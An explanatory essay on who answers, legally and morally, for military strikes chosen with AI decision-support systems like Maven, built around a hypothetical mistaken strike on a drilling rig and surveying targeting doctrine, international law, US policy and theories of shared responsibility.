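# Who answers for military decisions made with AI decision support: assigned responsibility and actual control

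## What decision-support systems do and what accountability requires

A military decision-support system is software that analyses data and gives predictions, rankings or recommendations to a human, who makes the decision. Armed forces have used such software for decades, often for routine tasks such as calculating how far an aircraft can fly on its remaining fuel. Over roughly the past ten years, they have added machine learning, in which a program learns statistical patterns from large amounts of data. Military staffs now use these systems to find targets, rank them and choose a weapon.

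The Maven Smart System, which the American company Palantir builds for the US Department of Defense, is one of the best-documented of these systems. Pentagon officials told a conference in September 2026 that Maven had more than 100,000 users, twice as many as in January, and had helped American forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of war with Iran (Harper, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, 2026). A month later, the Marine Corps opened it to all its commands (Terrill, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*, 2026).

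Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands American forces in the Middle East, wrote in March 2026 that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) uses the line as an epigraph. Critics mostly accept that a human signs off on these decisions, but they doubt whether that person can tell a good recommendation from a bad one. Their doubts have grown since an American missile hit a school in the Iranian town of Minab, eleven days before Cooper wrote.

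### Support and autonomy

Once someone activates an autonomous weapon, it identifies, selects and attacks targets with no further human input. A decision-support system may describe (these shapes are vehicles), predict (the convoy will probably turn north) or recommend (hit this one first, with that battery), but a person has to act on the output for an attack to happen. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, compare the safety consequences when each system mistakes a civilian for a combatant. The autonomous weapon attacks the civilian unless something stops it, whereas the decision-support system's mistake harms nobody until a person believes the output and acts on it. Protection therefore depends on whether users can challenge, correct or disregard the output.

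Another difference is that an autonomous weapon operates at the moment of attack, while decision support can be used at almost any point in the targeting cycle. This cycle is the sequence of steps by which a military sets objectives, develops and approves targets, strikes them and assesses the result.

In practice, that distinction depends heavily on settings and habits. Blanchard and Bruun give the example of the American Patriot air-defence missile. The same missile has a manual mode, in which the operator decides whether to engage the target the system has selected, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system engages by itself. Palantir's software allows something similar. Rozouvan's *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting* gives an example from a company representative, in which a message goes straight to an aircraft's fire-control computer and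 the pilot need only confirm the engagement by releasing the missile. In trials, a soldier on the ground approved targets and passed them on from a phone or tablet.

Both arrangements keep a human in the loop, meaning that the system cannot act until a person approves, but that person's part in the decision may be reduced to pressing a button. Blanchard and Bruun worry about the human becoming a "passive approver", and Bode (2025), in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, argues that a human placed only at the end of the process provides only the appearance of control. Bode adds that focusing on the final click draws attention away from earlier stages, such as data preparation. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, keep the word "support" because it is in common use, but warn that using it assumes the software helps,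 which still needs to be tested.

So which side of the line a product falls on depends on what the people around it do, not on its name.

### One target through the cycle

Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon project to bring AI to the armed forces. It first used computer vision, software that recognises objects in images, to analyse drone video that nobody had time to watch. Google was an early partner but left in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir took its place. The present system is closer to a shared workspace for the whole targeting staff. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from CSIS, a Washington research institute, the version at US Central Command drew on 179 data sources in 2024 and showed their data on one map. Before that, staff had moved detections by hand between eight or nine systems.

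Maven has also included large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, since late 2024. Staff can upload documents and ask questions about them, set up assistants for particular jobs and build small tools without writing code. Sean Batir, a former technology chief for Maven, told the journalist Katrina Manson that the models can help analysts interpret an adversary's intentions, develop courses of action and look for patterns over time in thousands of computer-vision detections. These tools ran on Anthropic's Claude. Early in 2026 the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic over the company's limits on Claude's use. It declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which required the Pentagon's vendors to remove the model. A federal judge blocked that designation in August (Prior, 2026, *Federal Court Strikes Down Pentagon AI Ban, Clearing Path For Palantir*). It is unclear which model Maven's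 users have now.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the American manual on targeting, divides the targeting cycle into six phases. The phases overlap and loop back, but a single target goes through them roughly in order. Suppose the target is a truck-mounted missile launcher in a walled yard at the edge of a town.

Before anyone looks for the launcher, the joint force commander, who commands all the services' forces in the operation, issues guidance on which kinds of target come first, what counts as adequate identification, who may validate a target and who may approve the target list. Software contributes little at this stage. Blanchard and Bruun think that AI support for setting objectives is still mostly an aspiration.

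Then a satellite passes over. A computer-vision model labels the long vehicle in the yard as a launcher, and a yellow box appears around it on the map. The U.S. Field Artillery Association's *XVIII Airborne Corps BAS-T Employment* says such detections reach everyone on an Army corps staff in real time, including the artillery intelligence officer and the imagery analysts. An analyst has to look at the picture and accept or reject the label.

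The target developer has the harder job of establishing what the yard is for and what an attack on it would achieve. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* distinguishes a target's physical characteristics, which a sensor can detect, from its functional characteristics, which usually can't be observed directly and which staff may be able to determine only by speculation and a good deal of inference. A yellow box on a satellite image is evidence of physical characteristics. To determine the functional ones, the developer needs reports, intercepts and history, which the language models can help search and summarise. According to Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, commanders can also have the combined system generate lists by type of target and rank them by strategic importance. If the file is sound, the developer's command nominates the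 launcher for the joint list of priority targets.

Software may well make this phase safer. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe staffs who keep target lists for air campaigns in spreadsheets and slides, with versions that come to differ between headquarters. They warn that the resulting errors can endanger civilians and friendly troops.

Next, a specialist called a weaponeer works out which munitions would destroy the launcher. Maven proposes and ranks the aircraft or batteries that could deliver them, and the user can compare these options by time to strike, distance and fuel.

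A military lawyer then advises the commander on the law of war and the rules of engagement, and civil affairs staff advise on civilians and protected sites nearby. The commander, or an officer with delegated authority, approves the target, sends it back or refuses it. Pentagon policy still requires humans to select all targets (Defense One, 2026). At this stage, Maven carries the request up the chain of command. But by the time the request reaches the commander, the launcher already has a label, a rank and a suggested weapon. Rosen and Anderson-Samways object in *AI Decision Support Systems* that such systems "structure the decision space before the human enters it".

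Once a human has approved, Maven can send the target's details and the fire order directly to the artillery's command software, and a crew fires. An air strike is slower because it goes through a daily schedule of missions, which staffs need 72 hours to plan under the standard cycle. Joint doctrine gives the unit's planners access to the target file and the reasoning behind the nomination. Planners presumably vary in how much of this they read before a launch.

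Finally, a damage assessor studies new images of the yard and records what the strike did. Klare reports that Maven can review such assessments and produce new target lists within minutes, so a mistaken assessment may become the basis for another nomination.

The figure that supporters of this arrangement cite most comes from Army exercises. Probasco (2024), in *Building the Tech Coalition*, found that the 18th Airborne Corps, using Maven and roughly 20 people, matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had used more than 2,000. The CSIS explainer says that Maven can speed up decisions without reducing rigour or judgement. The exercise result doesn't establish this, because it measures how much work a small staff can get through, not how often the approving officer would notice that a target identified as a launcher was something else.

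It is also a mistake to overstate the AI's role. In March 2026 Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, gave a public demonstration in which he went from detection to strike in a few clicks. DefenseScoop's *DOD components face 'aggressive' timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026) quotes a former senior defence official who complained that viewers had concluded AI was running the war. "It isn't," the official said, and called the video an extended commercial for Palantir. The official has a point, because at every phase of the launcher's progress it was somebody's job to look.

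### What it takes to answer for a decision

People use "accountability" loosely, for anything from honesty to punishment. Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, offered a narrower definition in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) that suits military decisions well. He defines accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum, in which the actor must explain and justify their conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. This definition covers a major before a court martial and a defence minister before a parliamentary committee, but not a spokesperson who reads out a statement and takes no questions.

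Under this definition, an actor can be held accountable without deserving the consequences. Navies have long made a captain answer for a ship that ran aground while the captain was asleep, because captains who expect this will train their watch officers properly. Whether the captain is to blame is a separate question. Aristotle held that force and ignorance can each make an act involuntary, and philosophers since then have looked to two conditions to decide blame.

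The knowledge condition is that the person knew, or should have known, what they were doing and what would probably come of it. A pharmacist who hands over the wrong drug because she never read the label meets this condition, because she should have known. The control condition is that what happened depended in the right way on the person's own choice. The meaning of "the right way" is contested. Harry Frankfurt argued in 1969 that people can be responsible for what they do for their own reasons even when, unknown to them, something would have stopped them from doing anything else. An approval step in a targeting process exists to catch errors, so there it is enough to ask whether a refusal would have stopped or changed the strike.

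Bovens's relation and the two conditions together give two forms of accountability, the second more demanding than the first. A person has formal accountability for a decision when law, rank or procedure assigns them the duty to answer for it. They have operational accountability when they also had the knowledge, time and power to make the decision differently. Time is included because an officer with access to evidence can't use it without a chance to open it.

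In the yard example, two majors on different shifts, Adams and Baker, could each receive the same entry for approval: one launcher, high priority, high confidence, label confirmed by an analyst.

Adams opens the file and finds a four-hour-old satellite image marked with its date, an older image of the same yard, and an intercepted call that seems to mention a missile unit. She calls the analyst, who is fairly sure what the vehicle is, and asks what else it could be. She can hold the target until the next satellite pass without her superiors thinking it strange, but she approves it.

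Baker has little besides the entry. His copy of the image has no date, and he lacks the clearance to see the intercept. Maven restricts data by role and clearance, as Probasco describes, which is sensible for secrecy and for sharing with allies. The analyst has gone off shift, and more entries are waiting. Baker has every right to refuse, but nothing he can see suggests that this is the entry to refuse. He approves as well, and the two approvals look exactly alike in the log.

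Suppose the vehicle was a drilling rig, and a board of inquiry asks each major why they took it for a launcher. Adams can give her reasons. They may count against her, because the older image showed the rig at work and she missed it, but the board can examine them and find fault with her judgement. Baker can only tell the board that the target was on the list and that someone had confirmed the label. Both majors are formally accountable, but only Adams is operationally accountable, and that would still be true if the vehicle had been a launcher.

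Baker is not clearly innocent, either. He knew he couldn't check and signed anyway, which might be his fault, the fault of whoever designed his job, or both. Most officers who approve real targets probably have more evidence and time than Baker had, but less than Adams. That leaves two questions. When can the person who approves a target understand and correct what the software proposes, as Adams could? And when that person is in Baker's position, who answers for the strike, and for what?

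## What law and military policy assign to people

Suppose Major Baker approves an artillery strike on the vehicle in the yard, honestly believing it is a launcher. It is a drilling rig, and the strike kills four civilian drillers. Three bodies of law are relevant to the strike. The law of armed conflict governs how states and their forces conduct attacks. International criminal law punishes individuals for a short list of grave violations. A country's own military law lets it punish soldiers for smaller failings, such as carelessness on duty. A state can therefore break the law of armed conflict through a strike even when nobody is guilty of a war crime, and civilians sometimes die without any breach.

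### The duty to verify

The central text is Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Under it, the people who plan an attack and those who order it must take all feasible steps to check that the target is not civilian. They must also choose weapons and methods with the aim of sparing civilians, refrain from attacking if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage, and call off the attack if the target turns out not to be military. The United States has never ratified the protocol, but it accepts that customary law, which binds states without a treaty, requires feasible precautions.

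The wording covers the target developer who nominated the yard as well as Baker, because the developer was also planning an attack. In *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law*, Woodcock and Dorsey (2026) argue that the duty extends to maintaining target databases, because a force must keep verifying its intelligence over time.

Several states declared, on joining the protocol, that they understood "feasible" to mean whatever is practicable in the circumstances at the time, including military considerations. Baker could have telephoned whoever relieved the analyst, or held the target until the next satellite pass. A mobile launcher might have fired and driven off by then, whereas delaying a strike on a bridge would have had almost no military disadvantage.

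Baker did not have the older image that showed the rig at work, but his headquarters did. It seems right to measure feasibility by what the attacking force could practicably have done, not by what one officer with limited information could do. Otherwise a headquarters could reduce its legal duties by showing its approvers less. Courts have had few chances to rule on this.

Under Article 50 of the protocol, a person whose status is doubtful counts as a civilian. Under Article 52, an attacker in doubt must presume that something normally used for civilian purposes, such as a house or a school, is not contributing to military action. The Pentagon's Law of War Manual formerly stated that no such presumption bound the United States. Under a July 2023 revision, commanders are to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives.

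The amount of doubt needed to trigger the presumption is unsettled. No treaty gives a percentage, and the British military manual uses the phrase "substantial doubt" for doubt that remains after the commander has weighed the information. A model's reported confidence of 94 per cent does not settle the matter, because it is based only on the model's inputs and leaves out everything else known about the yard. A harder problem is that the presumption applies only when someone has doubts, and nothing on Baker's screen gave him reason to have any. The duty to verify protects the drillers better because it applies however sure the officer feels.

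### The reasonable commander

Lawyers judge an attack by what the commander could know beforehand, not by how it turned out. In the classic case, General Lothar Rendulic devastated northern Norway in 1944 to delay a Soviet advance that never came. American judges at Nuremberg acquitted him over the destruction in 1948 because they thought he had judged the military need honestly on the facts as they appeared to him, even though he might have been wrong.

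Later judges required more than honesty. When the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia tried General Stanislav Galić in 2003 over the siege of Sarajevo, it judged whether attacks were disproportionate by the standard of a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position, making reasonable use of the information available. Lawyers now apply much the same test, called the "reasonable commander" test, to the identification of targets, and an officer fails it if he believes something because he did not check the information he had.

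Whether Baker passes depends on which commanders he is compared with, and this worries Woodcock and Dorsey. Words such as "feasible" and "excessive" leave commanders some discretion, and lawyers decide its limits partly by asking what competent commanders do. If competent commanders come to approve targets quickly based on a software ranking, quick approval starts to look competent. Using the software would then help make deaths caused by its errors look like reasonable mistakes, where an earlier generation of lawyers would have blamed carelessness.

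Woodcock and Dorsey describe this as a risk and cite no court that has lowered the standard. They also write that faster practice does not release anyone from the duties of distinction, precaution and proportionality. Assaad and Dorsey (2025), in *Designing Lawful Military AI*, state more flatly that commanders must verify their targets whatever technology they use, and cannot outsource that duty to it. The text of Article 57 supports them, because a habit of not checking is not evidence that checking was impracticable. One could even argue that the standard should rise. If Maven lets 20 people do the work of 2,000, the force has people to spare and can choose whether to use them for verification or for more strikes.

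The reply is right about the wording of the law but less convincing about practice, because the people who apply the "reasonable commander" test are mostly the armed forces' own lawyers and investigators. If their sense of what is normal drifted, courts would seldom have a chance to correct it.

### The honest mistake

The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC), makes it a war crime to intentionally direct attacks against civilians or civilian objects. The attacker must have meant to target them. Article 30 requires intent and knowledge, and under Article 32 a mistake of fact excludes liability if it means the person lacked the required intent or knowledge. Baker meant to destroy a launcher, so on those facts he has not committed this crime, however careless he was.

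The separate war crime of launching a disproportionate attack does not apply to Baker either. It requires the attacker to know that the attack will cause clearly excessive civilian harm, and Baker expected to kill a missile crew.

An officer who suspects that the target may be civilian and signs anyway could be guilty under the Yugoslav tribunal's standard but not under the ICC's. The tribunal's judges held in the Galić case that "wilfully" attacking civilians, the wording of Additional Protocol I, includes recklessness but not negligence. ICC judges have read Article 30 more narrowly. In the 2009 case of the Congolese politician Jean-Pierre Bemba, they excluded recklessness in its usual sense of accepting a risk, and in later rulings they have required near certainty.

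Baker knew that he could not check, but to show that he was reckless, a prosecutor would need evidence that he saw a real risk that these particular men were drillers. Woodcock and Dorsey write that relying on intelligence known to be outdated is arguably "reckless disregard" of civilian harm. Their argument would fit an officer who had heard that the labels were unreliable or the files out of date, but it doesn't clearly fit one who had heard of neither problem.

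Military law can punish carelessness that international criminal law does not. In the United States, for example, an officer can commit dereliction of duty through simple negligence. In practice, commanders often impose only administrative penalties. In October 2015 an American gunship attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing 42 people. Its crew had mistaken the hospital for a building held by the Taliban. US Central Command's investigation found that some personnel had broken both the rules of engagement and the law of armed conflict, but it did not find a war crime because nobody had meant to hit a hospital. Sixteen people received administrative discipline, and none faced criminal charges.

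The rule that produced this result exists for good reasons. Officers in war have to decide on incomplete evidence, and a law that treated a mistaken major like the snipers of Sarajevo would blur a distinction that matters to nearly everyone. But when software sits between an approving officer and the evidence, the less the officer can see, the harder it is to prove a guilty mind. An investigator could cite the older image against Adams, who had it on her desk and missed what it showed, but not against Baker, who never saw it. The officer with the least control over a decision may therefore also be the hardest to convict for it.

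### The officers above

Command responsibility might seem to fill this gap. Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, a military commander is liable for crimes by forces under their effective control if the commander knew or should have known of the crimes and failed to take reasonable measures to prevent or punish them. A general who set Baker's quota of entries, restricted his access to files and ignored complaints about both would appear to have failed as a commander.

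The doctrine doesn't apply, however, because it requires a crime by a subordinate, and Baker committed none. The software can't count as the subordinate either, because a program has no intent and so can't commit the offence for which the general would answer.

If Baker had been reckless enough to be guilty, the next question would be what the general knew, and the authorities differ on how much knowledge is required. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (Malik, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) describes the disagreement in a discussion of cyber weapons that act on their own. The "should have known" standard in Article 28 is deliberately broad. The Yugoslav tribunal's appeal judges read their own statute more strictly in the case of Tihomir Blaškić, a Bosnian Croat general. They rejected a negligence standard and required information actually available to the superior that put him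 on notice of offences. Malik and colleagues object that a system working at machine speed may give no such notice before the harm occurs. Decision support is slower and leaves more traces, such as rejected labels and complaints from analysts, but these would warn the general of mistakes rather than the crimes Article 28 covers.

Prosecutors could instead accuse the general of ordering a crime. The Blaškić judges held that, to be guilty of this, a person who orders an act must be aware of a substantial likelihood that someone will commit a crime in carrying it out. A general who demanded approvals at a rate she knew would put civilians on the list might come close to meeting this standard. But here too, if every officer below her makes an honest mistake, there is no crime for her to have ordered.

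### What the state owes

A state can be responsible for its military's actions even if no individual is found guilty. Article 4 of the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility, which courts widely treat as stating customary law, attributes the conduct of a state's organs to the state. An army is a state organ, so, as Malik and colleagues point out, the state is responsible regardless of who or what within the army carried out the action. Under Article 91 of Additional Protocol I, a party to a conflict is responsible for all acts by members of its armed forces and must pay compensation for breaches if the case demands it.

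State responsibility still requires a breach. If everyone from the analyst to the gunner took every feasible precaution and the vehicle turned out to be a rig, most lawyers would call the deaths an accident. A minority hold that a state breaks the rule against attacking civilians whenever it attacks them, whatever its forces believed. The dispute hardly matters in Baker's case, because someone in the headquarters could practicably have checked the older image. The failure to do so probably puts the state in breach of the duty to verify, even though neither Baker nor his general is a war criminal.

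The table takes the same strike and changes only what the approving officer did and believed.

| The approving officer | War crime by the officer | Breach by the state |
|---|---|---|
| Made every feasible check and was still wrong | No | Probably not, if the rest of the force was as careful |
| Honestly believed the target was military but left out a practicable check | No, though military law may punish negligence | Yes, of the duty to verify |
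| Saw a serious risk that the target was civilian and accepted it | Yes by the Yugoslav tribunal's standard, probably not by the ICC's | Yes |
| Knew that the target was civilian | Yes | Yes |

Getting a state to pay is difficult because foreign states generally have immunity in national courts, and the International Court of Justice can hear a case only if both states have consented to its jurisdiction. After the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 people, Iran sued the United States in that court. They settled in 1996, and the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranian victims without admitting legal liability.

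### The software and the company that made it

Responsibility can also be assigned to the people who approved the system for use. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that acquires a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The Pentagon conducts such reviews of weapons under its own rules.

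It is less clear whether the duty to review covers a program that recommends targets. According to Blanchard and Bruun, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) would have states review software built into a weapon platform as a "means" of warfare, and software that influences how forces use their weapons as a "method". States have not yet addressed the question systematically.

A review may also go out of date. Assaad and Dorsey give the example of Maven, where an approval for the original video analysis might not cover the later targeting work. Models that change after deployment raise the same problem. Assaad and Dorsey therefore recommend that reviews continue throughout a system's life.

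Even a good review would not have caught Baker's mistake, because reviewers assess whether a system is lawful to use, not whether the vehicle in one yard is a rig. Assaad and Dorsey concede that Lavender and Gospel, the Israeli systems that reportedly generated targets in Gaza, could in principle pass a review. They think the problem is more how an army uses such tools. If a state skips a required review, the state is in breach, but that does not make Baker a criminal.

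Civilians can commit war crimes, so the supplier's engineers might be liable if they knew that the model confused drilling rigs with launchers. Bruno Tesch, who owned the firm that sold Zyklon B gas to Auschwitz, and his deputy were hanged in 1946 after a British military court in Hamburg found that they had known what the gas was for. The court acquitted the firm's technician after its legal adviser said that even a man who knew was not guilty if he could neither influence the deliveries nor stop them.

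The precedent gives the drillers' families little help because Tesch assisted in murder, while Baker made an honest mistake, which is not a crime that anyone can assist. The Rome Statute also requires that a person who aids a crime act for the purpose of facilitating it, and the ICC can try only natural persons, so it cannot try a company itself.

Civil suits face other obstacles, at least in the United States. Relatives of people killed on the Iranian airliner sued the government and the makers of Aegis, the *Vincennes*'s air-defence system. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal appeals court rejected both claims. American law exempts the government from suits over its forces' combat activities in wartime, and the court held that this exemption also barred the claims against the manufacturers. Later courts have disagreed about how far the protection extends, especially where a contractor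 departed from military instructions.

A separate defence, which the Supreme Court set out in *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), protects a supplier whose equipment met reasonably precise specifications that the government had approved. The supplier loses that protection if it knew of a danger that the government didn't and kept quiet, so the engineers' silence could matter. It is hard to say whether a general requirement to "detect launchers" is precise enough for the defence, because a learned model's behaviour doesn't come from a blueprint that an official could approve.

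The government itself has stronger remedies against a supplier, including contract claims and, if the company lied about the model's performance, fraud claims. It has taken more control of the software too. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) directs national security agencies to ensure that no company can disable a system that American forces depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. That makes it harder for the Pentagon to blame a supplier for not intervening, although the supplier would still have to answer for defects it built in or hid.

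### What "human judgment" requires in American policy

The best-known American rule is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define "appropriate". In a 2018 paper for United Nations talks, the US government called it a flexible term and said that no single level of judgment suits every context.

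Some of the directive's lesser-known clauses are more concrete. Relevant personnel must be able to understand and audit the technology and its data sources. The interface must be readily understandable to trained operators and show which actions the system will perform and which the operator must perform. The undated image on Baker's screen would have been hard to defend if these clauses had governed that screen.

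The directive's rules may not have governed Maven. The directive excludes systems "that are not weapon systems", and a map that displays targets does not look much like a weapon. But its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon system includes functions such as cueing potential targets to operators and prioritising the targets they have selected. One could argue that Maven becomes part of a weapon system when it sends a fire order directly to the artillery's software.

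Even then, little oversight would follow. Autonomous weapons generally need approval from three senior officials before development and again before fielding, but the directive exempts semi-autonomous weapons from that review. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the whole chain of targeting software as a weapon system, which it says would require a new definition.

The text may also soon be replaced. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), the January 2023 edition was still the latest in March. On 5 June the White House gave the defence secretary, whom the administration calls the Secretary of War, 90 days to update it. That deadline fell on 3 September, and no new edition seems to have been made public, so the 2023 text is the best guide to what the Pentagon requires.

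The memorandum that ordered the update states that commanders and agency heads "shall remain responsible and accountable" for obligations concerning free speech, surveillance, privacy and civil liberties. It does not specify who answers for a mistaken strike, although the passage could easily be taken for a rule about targeting.

Critics fear that the requirement of human judgment will not survive. Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) reported in March that a January Pentagon memo on AI had "apparently removed" it. That is uncertain, since the directive was still the policy that the White House ordered the Pentagon to update five months later. In a June letter, Senator Ruben Gallego asked the defence secretary how he would reduce the risks of any revision that limited commanders' ability to exercise judgment (Gallego, 2026).

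Some in Congress want to put the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" into statute. The Senate Armed Services Committee included it in its draft of the annual defence bill, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. A related bill in the U.S. Senate (2026) would have the Pentagon sort AI capabilities, as well as autonomous weapons, by the level of human judgment needed to reduce the risk to its own personnel and to civilians. On its face, the bill would cover a system like Maven. A statute would be harder to withdraw than a directive, but neither phrase specifies what Baker must look at before he signs.

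*Human-in-the-Loop or Loophole?* (2026), an essay by the analyst Khyati Singh in Small Wars Journal, proposes three tests for meaningful human control. Under this disputed standard, people must understand and influence a use of force enough to be responsible for it. The operator must be able to explain what inputs led to a recommendation and where the system tends to fail, must have enough time for a legal assessment, and must be free to reject the recommendation. Baker was free to reject the entry, but he could not have explained it. The tests are not binding, but an armed force could check whether its officers pass them, which it can't readily do with a standard like "appropriate".

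### Other governments and the United Nations

America's allies use similar phrases, according to an article in The Cove, the Australian Army's professional forum. British policy calls for "appropriate human oversight", and NATO's principles call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care" with clear human responsibility. Australia's defence AI policy, published in March 2026, requires uses of AI to be lawful (which includes Article 36 reviews), to follow values-based principles, and to have controls in proportion to the risk. The article endorses this policy but reports finding no published doctrine that turns it into a standard for the officer who approves a strike.

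The article shows why that matters with an invented case. An Australian commander receives a target from an ally's system, built by intelligence staff the commander has never met, and has to ask the legal officer whether they are working to the ally's standard or Australia's. Every state that has joined the protocol has the same treaty duties, but governments differ in the training, paperwork and checks they expect. In a coalition, the partner that built the tool has already made many of those choices.

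The UN General Assembly adopted resolution 79/239 in December 2024. It affirms that international law applies to military AI throughout a system's life, and it asks the Secretary-General to collect states' views. Blanchard and Bruun read it and earlier UN texts to mean that humans are responsible and cannot transfer that responsibility to a machine. The resolution creates no new duty for the officer who approves a target, and Assembly resolutions of this kind do not bind states.

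The longest-running UN talks, in Geneva, concern autonomous weapons, and their mandate does not cover software that leaves the attack to a person. Blanchard and Bruun wrote in 2025 that no multilateral forum was dedicated to decision support. In September 2025, 42 states told the Geneva group that they favoured "meaningful human control". Australia was not among them, according to The Cove, and its position has stayed close to those of the United States and Britain. Late in 2025, the General Assembly passed another resolution, which arranged informal exchanges on military AI for 2026.

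Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in Lima in November 2024 that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement did not cover conventional strikes such as the one on the yard. Extending the statement to conventional strikes would require deciding what counts as control. Baker was involved in the decision because the crew could not fire without his approval, but it is much harder to say whether he controlled it.

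## Divided authority and the dispute over a responsibility gap

The strike on the yard required Major Baker's approval and the work of an analyst, a target developer, a weaponeer, a lawyer and a gun crew. It also depended on the engineers who trained the model and the officials who decided which documents each person could open. Each of these people could truthfully tell a board of inquiry that others had done most of the work.

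### Many hands

The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). When many officials contribute to a decision, it is hard to hold any of them responsible for the result. Thompson rejected two common responses. Hierarchical responsibility places all the responsibility on the person at the top, whatever that person did or knew. Collective responsibility places it on the organisation, and so would treat the analyst who mistook the rig and the clerk who booked the satellite time alike.

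Thompson instead asks of each person whether their acts or omissions helped to cause the outcome, and whether they acted in ignorance or under compulsion. These tests are close to the control and knowledge conditions, and they excuse fewer people than they might seem to. Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, considers the official who says that someone else would have done it anyway. If that excuse cleared Baker, it would also clear the officer who would have taken his place, and the next one, until nobody was responsible for something that people plainly did. Ignorance excuses an official only if it was neither deliberate nor negligent. A superior can be responsible without having foreseen the particular error if she should have known that errors of that kind were likely, for example because her staff had strong incentives to finish fast.

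Even so, Thompson concedes that blaming individuals has a limit, because the harm may be much larger than the faults for which they deserve blame. Four men died after a series of small failings: a hurried glance, a missing date and a badly drawn access rule.

Computers make the problem worse. In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described four barriers to accountability in computerised work: many hands, "bugs", the computer as scapegoat, and ownership without liability. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, applies them to machine learning.

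Software increases the number of people who could have caused an error. Several teams write different parts of a program, which depends on other companies' programs and on hardware that may fail. Machine learning adds the people who chose the training data and often an outside firm that trained the original model. If a detector mistakes rigs for launchers, any of these could be the cause, although Cooper and colleagues think tracing such harms is a solvable technical problem.

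Developers have long talked about bugs as if nobody could prevent them. That excuse is more plausible for machine learning, because a statistical model always gets some cases wrong. Cooper and colleagues imagine a skin-cancer detector that its makers expect to be 94 per cent accurate. If it performs as promised, they can say that they expected the misdiagnoses. The supplier of a targeting system could say the same about its errors. But somebody decided that the system's error rate was good enough for choosing targets, and that person can explain why.

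People also blame the computer itself, which Nissenbaum compared to blaming the bullet in a shooting. Software companies keep ownership of their products but disclaim liability in their terms of service. Suppliers to the American military have stronger protection from liability under court rulings such as *Koohi* and *Boyle*.

These barriers make it harder to identify the people at fault or hold them to account, but they don't show that no one is at fault.

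### What one signature counts for

Five people who approve a target might each claim to bear a fifth of the responsibility. Whether they are right depends on the rule that combines their decisions.

*Responsibility and Blame*, by the computer scientists Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern, offers a way to calculate a person's degree of responsibility for an outcome. If the outcome would have been different had that person acted otherwise and everyone else acted the same, the act was decisive and the degree is 1. If the act was a cause but not decisive, the degree is 1/(*k*+1), where *k* is the smallest number of other things that would have to change to make it decisive. If the act was not a cause, the degree is 0.

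Suppose five officers vote on a target by majority rule, and all vote yes. If one officer had voted no, the target would still have passed 4–1. Her yes vote would have been decisive only if two of the others had voted no, making the result 3–2. So *k* is 2, and each officer scores 1/3.

Now suppose the five review the target in turn and any of them can veto it. A single veto would have prevented the strike with no other change, so *k* is 0 and each reviewer scores 1. Each would still score 1 if there were fifty reviewers.

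In a targeting cycle, a person with the authority to stop an entry is generally no less responsible for approving it because others approved it too.

The "degree of responsibility" measures less than its name suggests. Chockler and Halpern write that "degree of criticality" might have been a better term, since the only voter in a 1–0 election and a winning voter in a 100–99 election both score 1. The measure leaves out a person's intentions and alternatives, which a moral judgment has to consider. American law on civil wrongs also often rejects fractional responsibility. Under one standard principle, a wrongdoer's responsibility does not shrink because another wrongdoer also caused the injury.

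The score also depends on how one models the situation. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, sees this as an advantage because the argument is then about which model fits the world better. Suppose that refused entries went back into the queue and that the next officer would have approved the yard. Chockler and Halpern discuss a similar case, in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's gets there first. Suzy scores 1 if the model lets one hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock never hit the bottle, and 1/2 if one has to suppose that Billy never threw. Baker would likewise score 1 or 1/2, not 0, so the measure supports Thompson's view that "someone else would have" is a bad excuse.

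### What the reviewer believed

A person can cause a death without deserving blame for it, so Chockler and Halpern define a separate degree of blame. They work out the person's responsibility in each situation the person thought possible before acting, then average the results, weighting each situation by how likely the person thought it was.

A reviewer in the veto chain might think there is a 2 per cent chance that a building is civilian and expect the others to approve the strike. Her responsibility for a strike on a civilian building is 1 if the building is civilian and 0 if it is military, because in that case no such strike happens. Her blame is therefore 0.02 × 1 + 0.98 × 0 = 0.02.

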